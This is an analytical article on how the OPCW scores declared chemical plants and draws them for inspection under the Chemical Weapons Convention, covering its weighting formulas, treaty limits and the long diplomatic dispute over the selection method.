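The Secretariat had used an earlier version of the score, A14, since 2000. In 2011 the two ambassadors leading the consultations recommended better targeting "without the need for States Parties to provide additional information in declarations", which left the Secretariat to work with the data it already had.

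It kept the equation and the values of N, M, P and A, and changed only G. By then, inspectors had been visiting these sites for more than a decade and had seen which kinds of producer had relevant equipment. The Secretariat used their experience to re-sort the product group codes and give each one a new value.

This partly made up for the missing questions about equipment. If inspectors often find multipurpose reactors at pesticide plants, a high G raises the score of every pesticide plant, including those they have never visited. But because G reflects a whole product group, the score is too high for a pesticide plant with a single dedicated production line and too low for an unusually versatile plant that makes alcohols.

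The Director-General reported that A15 matched the relevance observed by inspectors better than A14 had, but he published no figure for the improvement. The Secretariat had used past inspections to set the new values, so a better match with those inspections would be expected. A stronger test would compare the scores with what inspectors found at sites they visited later.

The product groups have also changed since 2011. In *Product Group Codes*, an older list published by India's government, code 515 included "organo-inorganic compounds", a trade term for compounds in which carbon is bonded directly to elements such as phosphorus, sulfur or a metal. Sarin and VX both contain a carbon-phosphorus bond, which may help explain why the code received a G of 7.

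The 2022 list no longer includes this group under code 515. Butyllithium, a highly reactive compound used in synthesis, was an example for code 515 in a later version of the old list, *Appendix 4 of the Declarations Handbook*. The OPCW now puts it under code 524, which would lower its G from 7 to 1 on the 2011 values.

The new code 519, which covers methanol, urea, formaldehyde and some other bulk products, has no G value in the 2011 table. The OPCW now considers 13 of the 16 codes with the middle G value of 3 unsuitable for OCPF declarations, because they usually describe products such as plastics and inorganic chemicals that do not make a site declarable. If the Secretariat has not updated its table, a G of 3 applies mainly to nitrogen compounds, certain salts and metal complexes, and a miscellaneous group that includes ethers.

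### How errors and delays distort the score

The formula multiplies its factors, so one mistake can make a score several times too high or too low. The table starts with the four-plant site, whose correct score is 1,176, and introduces one error at a time.

| Error in the declaration | Resulting score |
|---|---:|
| The company counts its four plants as one | 147 |
| It leaves out its only PSF plant from the PSF section | 168 |
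| It chooses a product code with G = 1 | 168 |
| It gives the lowest production range | 392 |

Errors can also raise scores. If a company declares four sets of equipment in one building as four plants instead of one, its score is eight times what it should be. Companies commonly confuse units with plants in this way. N, the number of plants, is the only factor with no upper limit.

Late declarations leave the Secretariat with old figures or no entry. The OPCW's Director-General told the Executive Council in February 2009 that only 46 per cent of States Parties had submitted their declarations of the previous year's activities on time in the first half of 2008. Fewer than a quarter of those that missed the deadline explained their difficulties. Fifteen States Parties had not yet submitted or completed their initial declarations. The Council still receives regular reports on late declarations,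 such as the OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025).

Even an accurate declaration that arrives on time will be out of date when inspectors visit. The Secretariat selected sites for its 2022 inspections using the declarations it held on 5 November 2021. The latest annual declarations due by then covered production in 2020, so the data behind the scores were two to three years old by the end of 2022. In the meantime, a company could have closed a plant or started making a PSF chemical without any change in the site's score.

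The Secretariat checks the data before the draw. *Data Analytics and the CWC* (Gulay and Forman, 2015) describes how staff look for errors, ask for clarification and run several simulated selections. They correct the data where necessary and then freeze it for the official draw. These checks can catch a missing answer or a product code that suggests the site should not be on the list, but they are much less likely to reveal that a building declared as one plant actually contains four.

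Most errors are probably innocent, but a government could use the published formula to lower a site's score deliberately. Counting four plants as one would cut the score to an eighth and look like an ordinary misunderstanding. Inspectors could discover the miscount during a visit, but the lower score would make a visit less likely.

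## Drawing the sites to be inspected

Once each site has a score, a computer draws the sites for the coming year. Part IX requires a random draw that takes account of a fair spread of inspections among countries and what the Secretariat knows about each site. If the Secretariat chose only the highest-scoring sites, the operators of low-scoring sites would know that they would not be inspected.

The current method dates from 2011, and the Secretariat first used it for inspections in 2012. OPCW documents call it S/962, after the number of the note in which the Director-General announced it. The Secretariat starts with the number of inspections in the budget, sorts the sites into four pools and draws some from each.

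### How many sites to draw

The Conference of the States Parties approved 241 industry inspections in the budget for 2015. According to Gulay and Forman, 11 were for Schedule 1, 42 for Schedule 2, 19 for Schedule 3 and 169 for OCPFs.

The number has been lower since the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2025, inspectors made 200 industry visits in 39 countries, 130 of them to OCPFs, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). The OPCW plans 210 visits in 2026 and 241 in 2027. If OCPFs keep their 2025 share, they will receive about 137 of the 210.

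These numbers come from the two-year budget that the Conference approved on 25 November 2025 (OPCW, 2025). In its statement *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), India described 241 inspections as the established practice before the pandemic and urged the Secretariat to carry out all 241 in 2027. The Director-General warned in March 2026 that even that year's plan might not be feasible, because of worsening security, rising travel costs and restrictions in several countries.

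### Repeat inspections and mixed sites

The Secretariat reserves a share of OCPF inspections for sites that inspectors have already visited, which form pool D. The Director-General chooses this share and reviews it every year. It was 5 per cent from 2005 to 2011 and had risen to 20 per cent by 2015, when the Secretariat drew 34 repeat inspections out of 169.

The share of repeat inspections has since fallen. The OPCW reported 27 among the 162 inspections in the plan for 2021 (about 17 per cent) and 16 among the 162 in the plan for 2022 (about 10 per cent).

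Every repeat inspection means one fewer visit to a site that inspectors have never seen. But without repeats, a company could relax after its first inspection, and a country would drop out of the draw once inspectors had visited all its sites. In 2020 the OPCW found that three-quarters of the countries with inspectable sites had few or no uninspected ones left. For most of these countries, the chance of an OCPF inspection now comes largely from pool D.

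Pool D also contains some sites that have never had an inspection under Part IX. A *mixed site* carries out activities that fall under more than one part of the Verification Annex, such as making a Schedule 2 chemical in one building and ordinary solvents in another. If inspectors have already visited because of the Schedule 2 chemical, the Secretariat treats the whole site as inspected when it draws OCPFs. Gulay and Forman explain that this is meant to make a second visit less likely, although the site can still be selected.

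This rule saves inspections for sites that no team has visited, but it depends on the first team having learned enough about a site. A team that came to check a Schedule 2 chemical may have spent little time in the building that makes solvents, where the equipment may be easier to convert.

### Three pools for uninspected sites

The Secretariat ranks each country's uninspected sites by A15 score and divides them into thirds. It then combines the top thirds of all countries into pool A, the middle thirds into pool B and the bottom thirds into pool C. Pool A gets 85 per cent of the inspections left after the repeats, pool B gets 10 per cent and pool C gets 5 per cent.

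In 2015 there were 135 inspections left. The percentages give 114.75, 13.5 and 6.75 inspections, which the Secretariat has to round to whole numbers. Pool A would get 115, or 68 per cent of all 169 OCPF inspections that year.

The two ambassadors who led the consultations in 2011 took these percentages from the Secretariat's simulations. According to the OPCW Director-General's note, the split balances targeting against deterrence. Most inspections go to the sites that seem most relevant, but a site in pool C still has some chance of a visit.

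The three pools are roughly the same size, so a site in pool A is on average about 8.5 times as likely to be drawn as a site in pool B and 17 times as likely as a site in pool C. A small difference in score that moves a site into another pool can therefore change its chance of being drawn more than a much larger difference within a pool.

A site's rank also depends on the other sites in its country. A site that scores 20 might be in pool A in a country with simple plants and in pool C in a country with many drug and pesticide makers. In 2022, 14 per cent of the sites in pool A were of low relevance, with scores below 10. A single worldwide ranking would have kept most of these sites out of pool A. It would also have moved inspections away from countries with simple chemical industries, but the Director-General intended the geographical distribution of inspections to stay essentially the same.

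The Secretariat rounds the top third of a country's uninspected sites (pool A) to the nearest whole number, the middle third (pool B) up and the bottom third (pool C) down. A country with four uninspected sites therefore has one in pool A, two in pool B and one in pool C. If a country has only one, that site goes in pool B even if its score is among the highest in the world, because a third of one rounds to zero for pool A and up to one for pool B.

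Sites in the same country with the same score must go into the same pool, so the three pools are not always equal in size. The 2011 note has no rule for choosing the pool when tied sites fall across a boundary between pools. Ties are probably common at the bottom of the ranking, where many sites have the minimum score of 1.

### How the odds work within a pool

Within each pool, the Secretariat first calculates each country's chance of selection and then divides it among the country's sites. A country gets two kinds of points:

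**Geographical points: g = 1 + ½√n**

**Technical points: t = 1 + ½√T**

Here *n* is the number of the country's sites in the pool, and *T* is the sum of their A15 scores. A country with no sites in the pool gets no points.

The square roots give countries with few sites more points per site. A country with 100 sites in a pool gets 6 geographical points, while one with 400 gets 11, which is less than twice as many points for four times as many sites. The 1 at the start of each formula adds to this effect because it makes up a larger part of the total for countries with few sites.

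The Secretariat then works out the country's share of all the geographical points in the pool and its share of all the technical points. The average of the two shares is the country's chance of selection in a single draw:

**P = ½ × (g/Σg + t/Σt)**

Σ means the total for all countries in the pool. A country's expected number of inspections from a pool is P times the number of draws, and its expected total for the year is the sum of the results for pools A to D.

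### A pool with three countries

Suppose a pool has 20 draws and contains sites from only three countries. Country L has 400 sites that score 25 each. Country M has 100 sites that score 100 each, so its total score is the same as L's. Country S has four sites that score 25 each.

| | L | M | S | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sites (n) | 400 | 100 | 4 | 504 |
| Sum of scores (T) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 20,100 |
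| Geographical points | 11 | 6 | 2 | 19 |
| Share of geographical points | 57.9% | 31.6% | 10.5% | 100% |
| Technical points | 51 | 51 | 6 | 108 |
| Share of technical points | 47.2% | 47.2% | 5.6% | 100% |
| Average of the two shares | 52.6% | 39.4% | 8.0% | 100% |
| Expected inspections in 20 draws | 10.5 | 7.9 | 1.6 | 20 |
| Yearly chance for one site | 2.6% | 7.9% | 40% | |

L can expect the most inspections, but each of its sites is the least likely to be inspected. A site in S is about 15 times as likely to be selected as a site in L with the same score. It is also about five times as likely as a site in M, even though the site in M has four times its score.

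The last row divides each country's expected inspections by its number of sites. This is a fair estimate of a site's chance of selection if the computer removes each site from the pool after drawing it, but the 2011 note does not cover this point. If the computer can draw the same site again, a site in S has about a 33 per cent chance of being selected at least once. The difference is negligible for sites in L.

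In an ordinary lottery with 504 equal tickets, every site would have about a 4 per cent chance of being drawn. S would then average about one inspection every six years, instead of 1.6 a year.

### How a country's sites share its chance

The sites in each of the three countries have equal scores, so they share their country's chance equally. When the scores differ, the Secretariat divides the geographical share equally and the technical share in proportion to score. For a site with an A15 score of *a*, the chance in a single draw is:

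**p = ½ × (g/Σg × 1/n + t/Σt × a/T)**

Suppose the four sites in S had scores of 70, 20, 5 and 5. The total would still be 100, so the country's expected number of inspections would still be 1.6.

| A15 score | From the geographical half | From the technical half | Yearly chance |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 70 | 26.3% | 38.9% | 65% |
| 20 | 26.3% | 11.1% | 37% |
| 5 | 26.3% | 2.8% | 29% |
| 5 | 26.3% | 2.8% | 29% |

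The top site has 14 times the score of the bottom two but only a little more than twice their chance of being drawn. The geographical half gives every site in a country the same minimum chance. In a small country this minimum is high, so the score makes less difference than one might expect from the A15 formula.

Site scores also have only a small effect on the country's total inspections. If the score of every site in M doubled to 200, M's technical points would rise from 51 to about 72, and its expected inspections from 7.9 to about 8.7, roughly a tenth more.

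### The treaty's limits on inspections

Part IX sets two limits on the result of the draw. First, no site may receive more than two inspections a year under Part IX, though this does not restrict challenge inspections.

The second limit applies to the whole country and covers Schedule 3 sites as well as OCPFs. The combined number of inspections may not exceed the lower of these two figures:

- three plus 5 per cent of all the Schedule 3 and OCPF sites that the country has declared; or
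- 20.

Suppose the three countries in the example have no other declared sites and no Schedule 3 sites. M's limit is then 3 plus 5 per cent of 100, which is 8 inspections. The same formula gives 23 for L, so the maximum of 20 applies. It gives 3.2 for S, which allows three inspections.

M's expected number of inspections is 7.9, just below its limit of eight, but the actual number varies from year to year. If each draw is independent, M has about a 38 per cent chance of being selected nine or more times. The limit would then cut the number to eight, which lowers M's average to about seven.

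A country can receive three inspections a year plus 5 per cent of its number of declared sites, up to a maximum of 20, which it reaches at 340 sites. In each of the three pools in 2022, the country with the most uninspected sites had about 350. If this was the same country each time, as seems likely, it had about 1,050 uninspected sites in total. Inspectors would need more than 50 years to visit them all, even if they used all 20 inspections a year on these sites.

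Inspection figures from NACWC, India's National Authority, are consistent with this limit. India received 19 OCPF inspections and one Schedule 3 inspection in each of 2014 and 2017, reaching the limit of 20, and did not exceed it in any year between 1997 and mid-2024. Its 2014 total of 25 industry inspections included five at Schedule 2 sites, which do not count towards the limit.

When the computer selects too many sites in one country, the Secretariat gives the surplus inspections to other countries. The OPCW says it does this "according to the order of the selection process". This appears to mean that the Secretariat goes down the list in the order drawn, skips further sites in any country that has reached its limit, and takes the next eligible site elsewhere. For instance, if the draw selected M ten times, the last two inspections would go to L or S.

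These transfers weaken the link between how many inspectable sites a country has and how many selections it receives. For 2022, the Secretariat found a correlation of 0.98 between the two before it applied the limits and 0.89 afterwards, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The countries with the most sites lose inspections through the transfers, in addition to those they lose through the use of square roots.

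### The Council's guidelines

In October 2011, a month after the Director-General published S/962, the Executive Council adopted guidelines on the number of industry inspections. OPCW documents refer to the decision as EC-66/DEC.10. It covers all four types of industry site and includes these aims:

- inspectors should give priority to sites they have not yet visited;
- no country with inspectable sites should go more than about eight years between industry inspections; and
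- at least 50 per cent of these countries, and if possible 60 per cent, should receive an industry inspection each year.

Reserving a share of inspections for repeat visits helps with the first aim because it limits how many go to pool D. According to the OPCW, inspectors in 2016 visited 135 of the 2,737 OCPFs that had not been inspected before (4.9 per cent) and 34 of the 1,424 that had (2.4 per cent). These uninspected sites were about twice as likely to be visited as the others.

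A lottery makes the eight-year aim harder to meet. Under the published formulas, a long wait does not raise a country's chance of selection, except through the A15 scores of sites inspected in the previous ten years. A country with a 10 per cent chance of an inspection each year would have about a 43 per cent chance of going eight years without one. The Secretariat reported that it had not fully met this aim in 2016 or in any of the first four years of the guidelines.

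The third aim can conflict with the first. About 80 countries have inspectable industry sites, so the Secretariat needs to inspect sites in 40 to 48 of them each year. Many of these countries have few uninspected sites left. Reserving more inspections for pool D would help bring them into the draw, but would leave fewer inspections for sites that no team has visited.

The guidelines were still in use in their tenth year, which the OPCW's *Report on the Results of the Implementation of Policy Guidelines* (2022) covers.

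### The changes in 2019

By 2019 some States Parties had complained in the Industry Cluster that inspectors were returning to certain sites too often. Another problem was that the number of countries receiving OCPF inspections had fallen steadily since 2016, to 37 in 2019.

A recent inspection lowers a site's A15 score, but this has a limited effect because it reduces only the technical half of the site's chance of selection. The site still gets an equal part of its country's geographical share. If it is the country's only site in pool D, it also gets the whole technical share, however low its score.

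The Secretariat changed the method in 2019 to make quick repeat inspections less likely, though still possible. Its annual reports describe the results and refer to a separate paper for the details. In the 2020 plan, the sites due for a repeat visit had gone significantly longer, on average, since their last inspection, and the number of countries due for an OCPF inspection rose to 46.

The OPCW credited the changes with the wider spread of inspections but doubted that it would last. The plan for 2022 included 41 countries and fewer repeat inspections than the plan for 2020. Having fewer repeats may have contributed to the drop, since so many countries depend on pool D.

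### Running the draw

The Secretariat usually draws the sites in the autumn before the inspection year. It used data from 7 November 2018 for the 2019 inspections and data from 29 October 2019 for the 2020 inspections.

The data checks before the draw also cover inspection records, including those for mixed sites. In the simulated selections, staff look at how the selected sites are spread among pools and countries. An unusual result may point to an error, such as a recent inspection missing from the database. Once staff freeze the data, later updates do not affect the draw.

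The Director-General then runs the selection program, and the Secretariat passes the official list to its Industry Verification Branch, which handles the inspections.

Test runs are a risk in any lottery because staff who see several possible results could choose the one they prefer. Freezing the data and having the Director-General run the official draw both make this harder. Gulay and Forman do not mention an outside observer in describing the process. States Parties can compare the overall results in the annual reports with the published method, but the reports do not show how the computer chose each site.

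### The rules in 2026

The method in S/962, as changed in 2019, appears to be still in force. The Secretariat was using it in March 2023, when it reported on the 2022 selection. The agenda in the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) has no separate item on choosing OCPFs. Morocco's ambassador, Mohamed Basri, reported to that session on the informal consultations about the chemical industry, so States Parties still have a forum to propose changes.

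The Director-General can adjust parts of the method without a new agreement among States Parties. The 2011 note provides for an annual review of the share reserved for repeat inspections and of the 85, 10 and 5 per cent split, so the 2026 figures may differ from earlier ones. The treaty itself sets the limits for each site and country, so the Director-General cannot change them in this review.

The 2011 method in S/962 is still officially interim. Part IX lists proposals by States Parties as a third factor in the draw, but leaves States Parties to agree on how this factor should work. The S/962 method omits it and applies only until they agree on a permanent method.

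## Choosing the weights: the dispute between states with many plants and states with few

States Parties never finished the instructions for the selection method. Paragraph 11 of Part IX, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces, sets out three weighting factors for the draw:

- "equitable geographical distribution of inspections";
- the information it holds on each site's characteristics and activities; and
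- proposals by States Parties, on a basis that the Conference was to agree later.

The first factor does not define "equitable", and a country with hundreds of plants has good reason to interpret the word differently from a country with four. The Secretariat turned the second factor into the A15 score, and the third has never been used.

### Four meanings of "equitable"

An equitable distribution could mean the same number of inspections for every country. The treaty binds governments, and a government can violate it with only one plant, so on this view every government should face the same chance of inspection.

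It could also mean the same number of inspections for every region. The OPCW sorts its members into five regional groups, and paragraph 25 of Part IX mentions regions as one possible basis for states' proposals. But according to the OPCW, the African group had about 1 per cent of the inspectable sites at the end of 2012, so equal regional shares would have sent a fifth of all inspections there.

Someone who cares about companies might instead want every site to have the same chance of inspection, whichever country it is in. Someone who cares mainly about weapons might want inspections to follow risk, so that a country's share depends on the total relevance of its sites.

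The table applies these ideas (except the regional one) to the three countries from the earlier example. L has 400 sites that score 25 each, M has 100 sites that score 100 each, and S has four sites that score 25 each. The figures show how many of 20 inspections each country would receive on average, before applying the treaty's limits on each country.

| Rule | L | M | S |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal chance for every country | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
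| Proportional to the cube root of the number of sites | 10.8 | 6.8 | 2.3 |
| Present rule | 10.5 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| Proportional to the total A15 score | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| Proportional to the number of sites | 15.9 | 4.0 | 0.2 |

If every country had an equal chance of selection, inspectors would need 60 years to visit all of L's sites but would run out of new sites in S within eight months. The treaty's limits would reduce this imbalance. S can receive at most three inspections a year and M at most eight, so if any inspections above those limits went to the other countries, L would receive about nine a year.

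Under the proportional rule, which works like an ordinary lottery, S would have about a 28 per cent chance of going eight years without an inspection. This is a weakness because a small country could then assume that inspections concern only other countries.

The present rule falls between the two. L has four times as many sites as M but gets only a third more inspections, partly because M's sites have higher scores. If M's sites scored 25 like the others, M would get 6.3 inspections, L 11.9 and S 1.8. Actual results vary a good deal around such averages. The OPCW found that a country with about 100 sites received from one to eight inspections a year between 2009 and 2012.

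L's national authority has to host ten or eleven inspection teams a year, while the one in S hosts one or two. But a single company is far more likely to be inspected in S than in L, so which side is more heavily burdened depends on whether the burden is measured per state or per company.

Deterrence raises a similar disagreement. Equal chances per country look fair if the aim is to make every government expect inspectors. But they give much less assurance about what L is doing than about what S is doing. A government in L that wanted to hide a weapons programme would have 400 places to put it, each with less than a 2 per cent chance of inspection in a year. A government in S would have four places, all of which inspectors would know well.

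### The first draws, 2000 to 2007

When inspections began in 2000, the Secretariat used a two-step draw in which the computer picked a country and then a site within it. The OPCW described this method in a history prepared for the 2008 Review Conference, one of the special sessions held about every five years to review the treaty. In the first year, a country's chance of being picked was proportional to the cube root of its number of inspectable sites. As the table shows, this gives results fairly close to those of the present rule.

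From November 2001 the Secretariat instead gave every country with inspectable sites the same chance of selection, in order to spread inspections more widely. Later summaries, including the slides by Gulay and Forman, simplify this by describing the whole period from 2000 as one of equal chances.

The Secretariat developed the A14 score in 2000, but in the second step of the 2000 and 2001 draws it still chose sites by their production range and whether inspectors had already visited them. Sites that made more than 10,000 tonnes a year had the highest chance of selection. More than half of the sites inspected in those two years were dedicated plants for bulk chemicals such as methanol, urea and formaldehyde, with little flexibility in their equipment. The A14 score corrected this by favouring sites with medium-sized output, and the sites selected became considerably more relevant.

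However, a better score could not fix the first step. By the end of 2006, inspectors had visited every inspectable OCPF in 17 countries with relatively small chemical industries, and at least half of those in another 19. These 36 countries were about half of the 73 with inspectable sites, but they had fewer than 4 per cent of the sites. The five countries with the most sites had about 67 per cent of the world total, and inspectors had visited only 1.1 per cent of their sites.

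This is roughly what the rule would produce. If every country had the same chance, five countries out of 73 would receive about 7 per cent of the draws. 1.1 per cent of the five countries' share of the world's roughly 4,500 sites is about 33 sites, equal to 9 per cent of the 366 valid inspections up to then.

According to the same history, nearly all members agreed by 2008 that the method had to change, to distribute inspections more equitably and make them more effective. But they were still divided over the third factor.

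### Letting governments nominate sites

For the third factor, states' proposals, paragraph 25 required the Conference to decide how they should be presented. It was to do so at its regular session in the third year after entry into force, a year that ended in April 2000. Paragraph 24 allowed the Conference to decide at the same session how to divide inspections between PSF plants and other sites. If the Conference does not decide, paragraph 24 lets the Secretariat use its own expertise, but paragraph 25 has no such fallback. The Secretariat could therefore give PSF plants extra weight without waiting for the Conference, but it could not use states' proposals.

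The United States and Switzerland tried to fill the gap with a points system. The most detailed account is a leaked cable from the US Embassy in The Hague, *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2004), which reports on a workshop the US delegation held for about 45 participants in February 2004.

Under the plan, each government would have 100 nomination points to distribute as it liked among other countries' sites. The Secretariat would average the points from all participating governments. It would also assign 100 points for relevance, giving no more than 5 per cent of them to any one site and no more than 15 per cent to any one country. A separate weight for the number of sites would shift inspections from countries with small industries to countries with larger ones, without overwhelming the countries with the most sites.

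Much of the discussion was about collusion. Suppose five governments put all their points on plants in one rival country, and no other government nominates any site there. If 100 governments take part, the rival's sites get 5 of the 100 averaged points. If 25 take part, they get 20, and if only ten take part, they get 50. The US-Swiss plan therefore did not give nominations their full weight until at least 25 countries had submitted them. This helps, but with 25 participants, a group of five would still control a fifth of the points.

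It was also doubtful whether 25 governments would take part carefully. There were about 4,000 inspectable sites at the time, and few national authorities had the staff to read all the declarations. The US delegation suggested that a government could follow a simple rule instead. It could give its points to PSF sites in the five countries on its borders, give them to the ten countries with the most sites, or copy the Secretariat's distribution.

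None of these rules would have added much. Nominating one's neighbours brings regional rivalries into the draw, nominating the largest producers serves the same purpose as the geographical weight, and copying the Secretariat counts the same information twice. The third factor was presumably meant to use what governments know and the Secretariat does not, and a government would need to name particular sites to use that knowledge.

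Three delegations raised objections at the workshop. Italy feared that the process would become political if the Secretariat and governments could allocate points against individual countries. Brazil wanted any method to respect the treaty's rules on confidentiality. India, which the embassy described as the most vocal, questioned why the draw should select a country before a site, and why geography should count at both steps.

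The Italian objection is the hardest to answer. Averaging and minimum numbers limit how much a hostile group can do, but a government at the top of the list would still know that others had put it there. Brazil's concern can be partly answered, since Part IX already lets any State Party obtain the lists of declared sites from the Secretariat. Few have used similar rights. In February 2009, the OPCW's Director-General told the Executive Council that 17 States Parties had asked for and received other countries' declaration data in electronic form. India objected to the design, and a single-step draw would remove that objection.

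Nobody at the workshop argued that the existing method met the treaty's requirements, but states did not agree on the plan or on three later proposals. Sengupta and Hassan (2018) list these in *Optimal Site Selection Strategy for Inspection Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*: a formal US-Swiss proposal in March 2004, one from the Dutch facilitator Johan Verboom in May 2005 and another from the facilitator in May 2007. All three included nomination points.

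The most likely reason is that no group of governments had a strong reason to support the third factor. Governments that expected others to nominate their plants had reason to resist it. Those that suspected a particular site could already request a challenge inspection. Small countries wanted fewer visits, and they could get most of that reduction from a change in the geographical weight alone.

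### Why Schedule 3 was easier

States had agreed on a method for choosing Schedule 3 sites several months before the first OCPF inspection. The Executive Council approved it on 1 December 1999. A computer first selects a country, whose chance of selection depends on how many sites it has, and then selects a site within that country.

The rules for Schedule 3 sites list only two weighting factors, geography and the information available to the Secretariat. Because they do not mention proposals by States Parties, the Council could approve a complete method without addressing who may nominate whom. Schedule 3 sites and ordinary chemical plants also come under the same limit on inspections per country, so the limit cannot explain why the Council approved a method only for Schedule 3 sites.

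The stakes were probably lower too, since there were 434 inspectable Schedule 3 sites at the end of 2007, about a tenth of the number of OCPFs. Each site also makes a chemical that is already on a list, so states had less to argue about when judging relevance. Plants making the four toxic chemicals in the schedule, including phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, made up more than 65 per cent of the sites inspected.

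Even after states agreed on the method, the uneven spread of the industry affected its results. The OPCW's *Updated Assessment of a Methodology* (2013) reported that, as intended, every country with declared Schedule 3 sites had received an inspection by the end of 2012. But one country had nearly half of the 412 inspectable sites, and fewer than 20 of the 154 sites that inspectors had never visited were outside that country.

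The Secretariat planned 20 first-time Schedule 3 inspections a year and expected that all of them would soon have to take place in that one country. They would have used up the country's yearly limit, leaving no inspections for its many OCPFs. The alternative was to re-inspect more sites in other countries, but a country with a single Schedule 3 site might then be inspected more than once in three years. The Director-General recommended cutting the total from 29 inspections to 19, the number in the 2015 budget.

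Agreeing on a formula would not by itself have settled the OCPF dispute, because the same pressures appear under any rule once inspectors have visited most of the sites in small countries.

### The Director-General's change in 2007

On 22 May 2007 the facilitator of the OCPF consultations circulated a proposal with three parts, for geography, relevance and nominations. Three days later the Director-General, Rogelio Pfirter, announced that the Secretariat would use a new method from January 2008. According to Sengupta and Hassan, this method used the proposal's formulas for geography and relevance but left out nominations. The geographical formula had the same form as the one for Schedule 3 sites.

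This method, known as S/641, replaced the two-step draw with a single draw, and countries no longer all had an equal chance of being selected. The Secretariat still uses the S/641 formulas within each pool, but at that time all uninspected sites were in one pool.

Another leaked cable, the U.S. Embassy in The Hague's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC): Wrap-Up for OPCW Executive Council Session* (2007), describes a mostly favourable reaction. Many delegations praised the change in September as a step in the right direction. The African states and Cuba, which spoke for China and the treaty's members in the Non-Aligned Movement, called for the quick appointment of a new facilitator to settle the remaining issues. They did not treat the method as final, though by the embassy's account they did not ask the Director-General to withdraw it.

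Whether the Director-General had the authority to settle the matter alone depends on how one reads paragraph 11. It assigns selection to the Secretariat and leaves the choice of mechanism open. Inspections also had to start in 2000, so the Secretariat could not wait for agreement on every factor. But the paragraph lists three factors, and a method that uses only two of them is not the one the negotiators described. The Director-General avoided a confrontation by telling the Council that S/641 was an interim measure until States Parties agreed on a definitive method. The OPCW used the same wording when it revised the method in 2011.

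The first results matched his forecast. In 2008 inspectors visited more sites in countries with large industries, and more sites with high A14 scores. In a leaked cable from March 2009, the US State Department instructed the American delegation to support the method for another year, let others open the discussion, and pay particular attention to critics of the method and any alternatives they suggested. The cable did not name the critics.

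### Did the new formula improve detection?

Sengupta and Hassan tried to replace the argument about fairness with a test of which rule would lead inspectors to find at least one violation in the largest number of countries. Their research, partly funded by India's Ministry of Chemicals and Fertilizer, used the numbers of sites that 77 countries had declared by December 2006. They assumed that every inspection had the same small chance of detecting a violation.

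In one of their cases, the expected number of countries caught was 0.949 with equal chances and 0.978 with the 2007 formula. In another, with more inspections, the figures were 1.342 and 1.433. The new formula was thus 3 to 7 per cent better than the old one, and within about 1 per cent of the best result any rule could achieve. They concluded that the 2007 change was a step in the right direction.

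The evidence is weaker than it looks because the model assumes that any inspections the draw gives a country beyond its treaty limit are lost, whereas in practice the Secretariat passes them to other countries. Equal chances waste the most inspections in the model because they send so many to countries with low limits. Without limits, equal chances would do best by this measure, since a first inspection in one country adds more to the expected number of countries caught than a second inspection in another.

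The cube root rule from 2000 also did nearly as well as the 2007 formula, with scores of 0.978 and 1.427. As long as larger countries get somewhat more inspections and no country gets an overwhelming share, the exact curve seems to make little difference to this kind of detection. The model could not use real detection rates because inspectors had found no violations in 521 OCPF inspections by the end of 2007.

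The better argument for the 2007 change comes from the Secretariat's record of visits up to 2006. Under the equal-chance rule, inspectors would have kept returning to small countries where they had already seen every site.

### Relevance, cost and other priorities

States also disagreed about how much of the budget to spend on these inspections. At the 2007 session, they debated how to use €570,000 saved on the inspection of weapons destruction. Several countries, mostly from the Western European and Others Group, wanted to spend it on more OCPF inspections. Iran and South Africa, with some support from Mexico, wanted at least part of it for international cooperation, which includes training and research in developing countries. After a week of negotiation, the Council accepted the Director-General's plan to spend the money on training and equipment for inspectors.

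One argument for limiting OCPF inspections is that the treaty already ranks chemicals by danger. At a plant that makes a scheduled chemical, inspectors have something definite to check, while an OCPF is of interest only because of what it could make. On this view, limited money should go first to inspecting scheduled chemicals, and companies that make ordinary products should not have to bear the burden of inspections based on a suspicion that applies to much of the chemical industry.

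The Secretariat's 2008 history contains evidence against this ranking. The 28 declared Schedule 1 facilities had received the closest attention, with one inspected nine times, but all such facilities together had made only about one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals between 1997 and 2006. Most Schedule 3 plants ran a single continuous process and would be hard to convert. By contrast, 59 per cent of the inspected OCPFs with PSF plants had the batch, multipurpose equipment that the Secretariat considers most relevant.

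These findings do not fully refute the argument. Phosgene is poisonous as it leaves the plant, so a government that wanted to misuse it would not need to convert anything. The OCPFs were also a mixed group. Of those without PSF plants, only 14 per cent had batch, multipurpose equipment, and 55 per cent were dedicated continuous plants. The evidence supports more visits to certain OCPFs, but it is a much weaker reason for more visits to OCPFs in general.

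That distinction helped better targeting win support, because a country that disliked extra inspections could still agree that the existing number should go to the right sites. The 2008 Review Conference noted that directing inspections towards more relevant facilities was desirable, and the Executive Council said much the same twice in early 2010. The Secretariat had told the Review Conference that a decision on the third factor was overdue, but the Director-General was still urging States Parties to settle it the following February.

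Even supporters of targeting did not want inspectors to visit only the most relevant sites. In its 2009 cable, the US State Department wanted them to keep visiting a mix of high, medium and low relevance sites. The argument for this mix is the same as the argument for using a lottery at all.

### The compromise of 2011

The two ambassadors behind the 2011 method, Fauziah Mohamad Taib of Malaysia and Pieter de Savornin Lohman of the Netherlands, reported to the Council in June of that year. The things they left alone probably mattered as much politically as the three pools and the change from A14 to A15. They did not ask for more information in declarations, a prospect that had worried national authorities and companies. The revised method also left out the third factor, and the expected number of inspections in each country stayed essentially the same.

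The pools made this possible because the Secretariat splits each country's own sites into thirds, so favouring the top third moves inspections between sites in the same country. This was easier to accept than another change to the weights, as the example of L, M and S shows. Any rule that gives L more of the 20 inspections has to take them from M or S. Sending 85 per cent of first visits to pool A leaves each country's number of inspections unchanged, provided that all three have enough uninspected sites to fill each pool.

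A single worldwide ranking would have reopened the question of how many inspections each country should get. In July the Council asked for annual reports on the results.

### The dispute since 2012

Three more Review Conferences have met since then, in 2013, 2018 and 2023, and the method is still interim. Its interim status suits most of the parties. States that want a say in selection keep their claim to the third factor, states that fear being nominated do not have to accept that factor, and the Secretariat can continue inspections and adjust the method through notes by the Director-General.

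In 2007 the complaint about the geographic spread of inspections was that small countries received too many, but by 2020 the concern was that too few countries were receiving any, as OPCW (2020) recorded.

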